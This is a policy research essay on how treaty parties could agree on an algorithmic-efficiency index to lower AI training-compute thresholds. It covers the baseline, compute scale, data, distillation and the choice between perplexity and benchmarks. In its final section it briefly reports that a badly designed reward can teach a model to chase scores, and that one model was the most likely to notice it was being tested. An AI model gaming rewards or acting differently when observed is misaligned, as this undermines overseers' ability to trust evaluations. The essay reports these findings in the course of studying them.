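# Agreeing on a measure of AI algorithmic efficiency to lower treaty compute thresholds

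## Why a compute threshold would have to fall, and what number would drive it

Several researchers have drafted treaties to limit how capable AI systems may become, but no such treaty is in force. Most of the drafts rest on a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation above which a developer may not train a model, or may train it only under supervision or after reporting it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold would allow better models every year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) states that a cap on computation will not pause AI development even if it is set below common practice, because algorithms and training data keep improving. The parties would have to lower the threshold over time, and states that distrust one another would have to accept one figure for how fast to lower it.

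### What the threshold counts

Training an AI model is a very long series of additions and multiplications. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's *training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train it. People often confuse this total with chip speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make chip speed the reading on the speedometer.

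DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). By the paper's calculation, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

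Nobody has settled exactly what belongs in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They would have preferred to limit capability directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Developers can, however, estimate training compute before the run begins, and outsiders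 can check it because training needs large numbers of specialised chips.

Training compute is still only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. During the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It calls its proposed limit a gamble, and that limit assumes the algorithms and data that existed before the treaty. Lowering the limit as algorithms improve would keep the gamble roughly the same, but it would not correct an initial limit that was too high.

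### The numbers in the drafts and in law

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, so people can keep using powerful models that predate the treaty but can't change them much. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, data and compute estimate and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numbers but a different governing body.

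The older *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts its ban at 10^24 FLOP but begins regulation at 10^21, a tenth of MIRI's threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and finds lower limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, with one proposal setting an absolute ban only at 2.5 × 10^25. It also finds broad agreement that any such threshold needs regular revision. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* likewise calls for thresholds with a procedure to lower them as algorithms improve.

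Thresholds in existing law are higher and trigger milder requirements. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the part of the Act that sorts these models by risk. The provider then has to assess and mitigate risks, test the model and report serious incidents, but may still build it. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), but the consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the 10^25 threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

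President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

Most of the pressure on the EU threshold has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms the regulatory burden. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models looked set to cross the threshold within months. European practice may show how slowly officials revise a threshold, but it is a poor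 guide to how a treaty limit should move. The EU threshold is meant to identify the leading models of the day, so raising it is sensible when ordinary models begin to cross it. A treaty cap is meant to hold capability at a fixed level, so it has to fall as technical progress lets developers reach that level with less compute.

### Who may lower the number, and on what evidence

| Text | Who changes the threshold | Procedure | Evidence for lowering it |
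|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Head of the treaty's technical body, then the United States and China | Urgent changes apply at once and lapse after 30 days unless both states approve | No set standard; supervised runs give some view of trends |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Head of the technical body, then a council of 15 states | The same 30 days, then a majority vote if consensus fails | No set standard |
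| Miotti | Member states, later an international agency | Review in Geneva at least once a year; no voting rule in the revision article | A general acknowledgement that algorithms improve |
| European Commission | The Commission | Delegated act, a form of secondary legislation | Technological developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" |

None of these texts contains a formula for changing the threshold. Each leaves the size of the change to judgement at the time. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body halves the threshold and one of the two states withholds its approval, the old threshold of 10^24 FLOP returns on day 31. A run of that size now produces a better model than it did when the parties signed, so a state can loosen the treaty by withholding its approval.

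Yearly conferences are also a slow way to revise the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI adds that newer data suggest a faster decline. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler thought revisions might be needed as often as every couple of months.

The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better algorithms and allow supervised runs to use only techniques on an approved list. If these restrictions worked perfectly, the threshold could stay where it was. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for verification, and some progress would happen before any ban took effect. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft. If algorithmic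 efficiency triples each year, a two-year delay means that 10^24 FLOP on the treaty's first day would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or three times DeepSeek-V3's training compute, when the drafters chose the number.

### The indexing rule

An alternative is to write the adjustment into the treaty. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Call the cumulative gain in it since the treaty's start date the *efficiency index*, E(t), where t is the time in years. At the start E is 1. If methods at some later date need a tenth of the compute that the original methods needed for the same performance, E is 10. The basic *indexing rule* is then

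T(t) = T0 / E(t)

where T0 is the first threshold and T(t) the threshold at time t. The rule asks that a run at the legal limit should never yield more than a run at the limit would have yielded on the first day.

If T0 is 10^24 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years E = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the threshold falls to 10^24 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The same division lowers MIRI's supervision threshold from 10^22 to about 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

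The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s, or chips of equal total speed, outside monitored facilities, partly because such a cluster would need two years to reach the banned level. If the thresholds fell by a factor of 27, the cluster would reach the banned level in 27 days and the supervision threshold, which previously took a week, in under seven hours. To restore the original two years, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from sixteen chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues recognize that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. That is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research, along with the risk of sudden leaps in efficiency and of new approaches to AI that need far less compute. An efficiency index can help the parties decide how far to lower the limit, but it cannot make the lower limit enforceable,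 and at some point the limit will be low enough to cover hardware that no inspector can monitor.

The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. If one side thinks efficiency doubles each year and the other thinks it quadruples, their thresholds after three years are 1.25 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of eight apart. Many commercially interesting models would fall between those thresholds.

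An indexing rule also has to judge each training run by the threshold in force when it took place. Miotti's draft prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the ban threshold. Read literally, it would outlaw models that were legal when they were built once the threshold fell below them, even though they had become no more capable. The MIRI draft avoids this by limiting the act of training.

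### Why better chips do not enter the index

For a threshold in FLOP, E(t) should exclude improvements in the speed and price of chips. If a developer switches to chips that are twice as fast, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes half the time, and if chips get cheaper, the run costs less. In both cases the run still uses 10^24 FLOP and, with the same algorithm and data, produces the same model. Hardware progress does change how many actors can reach the threshold and how quickly, which matters a great deal to inspectors. The MIRI draft deals with this separately by capping the total speed of unmonitored clusters. Estimates of how fast the dollar cost of AI is falling combine hardware and algorithmic progress, so they cannot be used as E(t) without further work.

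The MIRI and Miotti drafts both use the figure 10^24, but not quite the same unit. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the raw total, whichever is higher, so switching to shorter numbers does not shrink the count. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no conversion, so on a strict reading a run in 8-bit arithmetic might hardly count toward the threshold. A treaty would need one counting rule before it could use any index to adjust the threshold.

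### What the parties would have to settle first

To calculate E(t), the parties must first agree on what to compare. They need an older model or training recipe to represent the original methods, a level of performance to hold fixed, and a test to measure it. They also need to choose a compute scale, because a technique may save more in a large run than in a small one. (Dividing both of MIRI's thresholds by 27, as above, assumes that it does not.) If efficiency improves faster in programming than in biology, the parties must also decide whether one number can cover both. The revoked American order had a separate, far lower threshold for biological models, which suggests that its drafters doubted that one number could.

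The index also depends on what counts as an algorithm. Miotti's definition covers any method that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of development, or that makes systems more capable, and his revision article mentions new ways of prompting a finished model. A technique that halved the data a model needs but left its compute unchanged would meet that definition without changing E. Improvements after pre-training are a larger worry. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many of them raise capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The threshold will fall too slowly if the index leaves them out, but including them would require the panel of experts that computes the index to judge how well each developer applies methods that the developer may prefer to keep secret.

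Finke, writing about the conditions for raising a limit, observed that there is generally a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, which also applies here. Both sides could easily recompute an index built on one fixed test, but it might miss the progress that matters. An index that tried to capture all dangerous progress would rest on judgements a rival could dispute. The parties would also have to decide how to turn a range of estimates into a single legal number, which side bears the risk if that number is wrong, whose training records the estimate may draw on, and who has the authority to declare the result.

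## Defining the gain: baseline model, compute scale and what counts as an algorithm

The efficiency index is meant to record how much less compute later methods need than those in use on the treaty's first day. Researchers call the saving from one method to another the *compute-equivalent gain*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it as a function of compute. Let A be an old training method and A′ a new one. If a model trained with A′ on C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as a model trained with A on C FLOP, then f(C) is the gain at that scale. With f(10^24) = 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match what the old one does with 10^24. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, from network design to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text.

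Earlier studies mostly treated f as a single number. Whether that is right depends on how fast each method improves with compute. Suppose a model's prediction error, above a floor that no model can get below, falls as aC^(−α) with the old method and as bC^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the new method saves the same fraction at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with compute, making it a *scale-dependent gain*. Published estimates often assume that the fraction saved is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers efficiency growth from test scores, makes this assumption in its main model but acknowledges in an appendix that progress may also change the slope.

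The treaty's indexing rule should use the efficiency gain at the original threshold, T0. This is E(t) = f_t(T0), where f_t compares the methods of year t with those of the treaty's first day. The gain may differ for small laboratory models or the largest commercial ones, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP and a supervision threshold at 10^22 FLOP may each need their own index.

### How much the gain depends on scale

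Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then tried to identify the innovations behind that figure. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. Their test model was a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After each removal, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

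The individual savings were small. A newer activation function gave a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44, a better optimiser 1.67 and the best change in normalisation 1.87. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together with the gain from replacing the older LSTM networks with Transformers, they come to 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. To build an index, an expert panel would therefore have to test whole training recipes rather than multiply the gains that individual papers report.

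In the second set of experiments, which tested the effect of scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a curve of error against compute to each family. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. By the formula above, the Transformer's advantage grows about 1.9 times with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage was 7.9 times at a fairly high error and 29 times at a lower one. Removing the refinements made since 2017 hardly changed the Transformer's exponent, so those refinements seem to reduce compute by about the same factor at any scale.

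Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit depended on scale. Until 2022 developers followed a rule that made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and correcting it saved more compute as models grew. The researchers extended all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, correcting the rule multiplied it by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20-fold.

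The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. If the true gap between the two exponents is up to a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves set to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The paper also warns that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. It includes no experiments on training data, takes its estimate for one important design from other papers, and covers innovations only through 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), described an earlier version's extrapolation over five orders of magnitude as heroic, and pointed out that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

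The finding that gains can grow with scale is better supported, because it appears within the measured range. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) offer some independent support in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, for which they trained small language models at two sizes. Techniques they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Techniques they expected to need large scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Two small sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but the result shows how a panel that tested new methods only in small runs might dismiss one that saves a great deal of compute at the treaty limit.

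### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can yield very different rates of progress, depending on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, developers make no further inventions and train the same design with more compute each year. The design is a Transformer with a *mixture of experts*, which uses only part of the network for each word. Measured against an LSTM, efficiency rises by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at every larger scale. If the baseline is instead a *dense* Transformer, which uses the whole network for every word, the gain stays at a factor of two, so efficiency rises by 0% a year.

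The table applies those two rates to a threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The last two rows take the paper's totals for 2012 to 2023 at two scales and spread them evenly over the eleven years.

| What the parties choose | Measured gain | Index after five years | Threshold after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM as baseline | 63% a year | 11.5 | 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Dense Transformer as baseline | 0% a year | 1 | 10^24 FLOP |
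| Comparison at 10^16 FLOP | 20 times in eleven years | 3.9 | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Comparison at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360 times in eleven years | 40 | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

A state that wanted a lenient limit could make a respectable technical case for a recent baseline or for small test runs.

The zero in the second row is open to dispute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, cites two later studies of mixtures of experts. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, efficiency would rise against the dense baseline too.

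A treaty, though, avoids much of the baseline problem. The 63% comes entirely from developers using more compute each year, which a cap forbids. The parties can instead fix the score that the best first-day recipe reaches with 10^24 FLOP, and measure each year the least compute needed to reach it. The old baseline then cancels out. If an LSTM would need 100 times the compute of the first-day recipe to reach the score, and 400 times the compute of a later recipe, the later recipe is four times as efficient. Another old model might need 10 and 40 times the compute, which gives the same fourfold gain.

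A panel would also not need to extrapolate from tiny models, because a thousand H100s would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days at the speed MIRI assumes for its sixteen-chip cluster. The parties would still have to agree on whose training recipe to use as the first-day baseline. The weaker that recipe is, the lower the score later methods have to match, so they need less compute and the threshold falls further.

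How fast the index would rise under a cap is uncertain. Forethought argues that if most past gains needed growing compute, a cap would hold capability down better than the usual estimate of threefold yearly progress implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected ever larger runs, and under a lasting limit they would have good reason to look for methods that favour small ones. This is a good argument for measuring the gain every year instead of writing a historical rate into the treaty.

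### Frontier and catch-up progress

When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a given level of performance, and each developer can get more from a fixed budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Because the largest spenders also benefit, they tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

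*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from MIRI, draws a related distinction. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in compute needed to reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. *Frontier progress* is the gain in efficiency at the highest capability yet reached. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can train on the first model's outputs and already know the capability is possible.

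A ban is meant to stop anyone from building a system more capable than any that exists, so its compute threshold should fall at the rate of frontier progress. Copying a strong model lets a developer match it with little compute but helps much less in surpassing it. If the threshold fell at the catch-up rate, the ban would outlaw many runs that could only reproduce what existing models do.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the largest current runs, which Forethought puts at about 10^26, but better methods shrink this safety margin. One objection to lowering the limit is that, for some years, a run at the limit would only repeat known capabilities. If efficiency tripled every year and the limit stayed fixed, however, such a run would match today's largest runs after a little over four years, and could then go beyond them.

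Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up progress, which anyone can estimate from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress depends on what old methods would have achieved with more compute than anyone gave them, and under a ban nobody may train at the frontier to find out. The closest substitute is a controlled comparison at the treaty limit, in which the panel trains the first-day recipe and the new recipe from scratch, without outputs from stronger models.

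The supervision tier is meant to let inspectors see a run before it reproduces a dangerous capability, whether the developer invented a method or copied a model, so it should follow catch-up progress. Setting the threshold too low burdens developers with paperwork and delay, which is a smaller harm than an unseen dangerous run. But if catch-up progress were tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would drop to 10^19 after three years, and sixteen H100s could finish a run of that size in about ten minutes. Inspectors could not follow every such run, so the parties would have to set a floor and rely on other controls, such as limits on access to the strongest models.

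### Better training data

Developers often describe any saving as algorithmic progress, even if it doesn't reduce the FLOP count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company whose engineers raise its use of chip capacity from 40% to 60%. The company might report a gain of 1.5 times, but the run still takes the same number of operations. The index should exclude such savings, as it should those from faster chips.

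Data is a harder case because it changes how much compute a given capability takes. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge observes that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture, and credits the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from data and model recipes separately. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because prediction error is not comparable between models trained on different text. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly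 independent, so their combined effect is a reduction by a factor of about 44.

At those rates, an index that counted only model recipes would lower a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to 3.4 × 10^23 after five years, while one that also counted data would lower it to 4.2 × 10^22. Leaving data out would let a run at the limit become about eight times more efficient without any change in the law.

Including data also creates problems. Developers increasingly write or buy training material aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure, and Millidge compares the resulting models to a child coached from birth for one exam. Some of the measured gain may come from this coaching. The gain may also shrink with scale, and Patel and Han's 12.0 comes from runs a hundred thousand times smaller than the proposed ban's threshold. They suggest that small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little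 capacity to waste, while large ones can absorb poor text along with the good.

On balance, the index should include data, because leaving it out would be a large omission. The parties would need to preserve the first-day dataset along with the first-day recipe, and measure the gain near the limit. MIRI's draft already counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models.

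### Copying from stronger models

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI's Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain, but only if the measure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Distillation is the main practical reason for giving the two tiers different indices. If the index for the ban includes it, that index will jump whenever a strong model's outputs become available, even if no training method has improved. But small developers could reproduce known dangerous capabilities unobserved if the index for the supervision tier leaves it out.

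The parties could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Any student of a 10^26 FLOP model would then exceed the 10^24 limit, effectively banning distillation from the strongest models. This ban would be hard to enforce because the internet contains a lot of AI-written text, and a developer could train on much of it unintentionally. A milder rule would count only the compute spent generating the training text, as the EU does for synthetic data.

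### Later training and computation at run time

After pretraining, developers train models further, often with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful answers. The resulting "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on a test of PhD-level science questions. Comparisons between two of Anthropic's Claude models gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

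The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute used. Ho and Berg compared Claude with and without extended reasoning, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the additional computation at run time. If the two effects multiply to a tenfold gain, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. These figures are rough because Ho and Berg had few models to work with, had to guess which reasoning model came from which base model, and found that the gain varied widely between tests. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

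Later training belongs in the index because it changes the model and uses compute that the MIRI draft counts. Leaving it out would also give developers a reason to move their effort there. However, including it makes the index depend heavily on the choice of test. A treaty signed now would not apply the tenfold gain, because the recipe on its first day would already include reasoning training, and only improvements after that would count.

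The index and the threshold must cover the same stages of training, but current reporting makes that hard to check. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, estimates the model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of words). This estimate includes distillation but leaves out reinforcement learning, and the report's figures for rival models cover different stages.

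Post-training, the further training of existing models, needs its own efficiency index. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals and lists only MIRI's as setting a numerical limit on post-training, at 10^23 FLOP. The limit applies to models that may already be at the frontier, and a better post-training method could push them past the frontier without new pretraining. The index for this threshold should therefore measure how much capability a fixed amount of post-training compute adds.

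The index should exclude run-time computation. A model can score higher by reasoning for longer, so the measured gain would depend on how much computation the tester allowed. In Ho and Berg's data, extended reasoning made Claude produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Lowering the training threshold in response to such gains would not stop people from running the models they already have for longer. Cunningham and colleagues treat efficiency in training and efficiency in use as separate quantities, and a treaty could do the same.

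The drawback of leaving out run-time gains is that a model trained legally at the limit may become more dangerous as people find better ways to run it. A training threshold cannot prevent that, so the parties would need separate rules on how much computation people may use to run a model. For the index, the panel can give the old and new models the same run-time budget in every test. Reasoning training would then count to the extent that it helps within that budget.

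## Choosing the reference task: prediction error, benchmarks or a composite score

An efficiency index compares the compute that two training recipes need to reach the same performance, so the parties have to agree on a test of performance, called the *reference task*. The test has to stay the same for years, because a change in it would look like a change in efficiency. Its content has to stay out of training data, or a model could score well from memory. It has to show differences between models about as strong as those the treaty limits. Experts from both sides, meeting as a *technical panel*, have to be able to run it and get the same result.

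The panel could measure a model's error in predicting text, its score on a single benchmark, or a composite of many benchmark scores. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated prediction error and composites in November and December 2026. They wanted a way to pace their own industry, not to support a treaty, but the figures they released show how each measure behaves on the strongest models.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

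During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Pretraining loss* is its average prediction error. To calculate it, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Some writers call the loss "log-perplexity". *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

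Loss has predicted ability well, at least under controlled conditions. Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. But the models all used the same body of text, network design and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), none of which rival states would share.

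### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence.

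OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 杨's report on the Chinese site DoNews, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). Below 0.8, models became far better at hacking and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

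Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, although he does not know what they will be. A model in that range would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central passage, a proposal that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

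Loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling the way a benchmark does. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before later training begins.

Pachocki also concedes some weaknesses, according to 杨. Nobody knows how much of a text is unpredictable even in principle, and as loss approaches the floor this sets, a tiny fall might bring a large gain in intelligence. People also learn which abilities accompany a particular loss only in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

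Relying on hindsight to tell what a model with a given loss can do is a serious problem for a capability limit, which has to name a dangerous loss in advance. It matters less for an efficiency index, because the panel only has to work out how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss.

That reasoning only works if two models with the same loss are about equally capable. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models improved a great deal in that time, almost entirely through later training.

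### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper praises OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, which falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. Anthropic's numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, which doesn't show that Claude predicts better, because each company tests on its own data in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are therefore comparable.

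Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a scale by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
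|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in their public configurations but its own models in their best internal configurations, so comparisons between the two companies are unreliable. Comparisons within OpenAI's series avoid this problem, and Epoch AI's original scale ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order.

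Epoch AI estimated a ninefold gain from GPT-4o to o1. If training accounts for a factor of three and longer reasoning at run time for the rest, an index that recorded the training gain would lower a treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23. An index based on loss would leave the threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

An index based on loss could even raise the threshold. Suppose developers get better models by moving a third of their compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. At the same total compute, the new recipe gives a higher loss because it includes less pretraining. Measured by loss, it is less efficient, so the index falls below 1. Dividing the threshold by the index then gives a higher threshold, just as models trained at the threshold become more capable.

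### Gaming the measure

Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, a developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of a run, add a second training objective, or test on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be capable of anything else. Lowering a composite capability score is harder, because a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about its results.

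People disagree about how much worse loss is than the alternatives. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial.

Under a treaty, a state that wanted a lenient threshold would have the same motive to make new methods look weak. The panel can prevent some of this by training the models itself instead of accepting reported losses. But a state could still submit a mediocre training recipe and withhold a better one, whatever the reference task is.

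Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. A badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the rating for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

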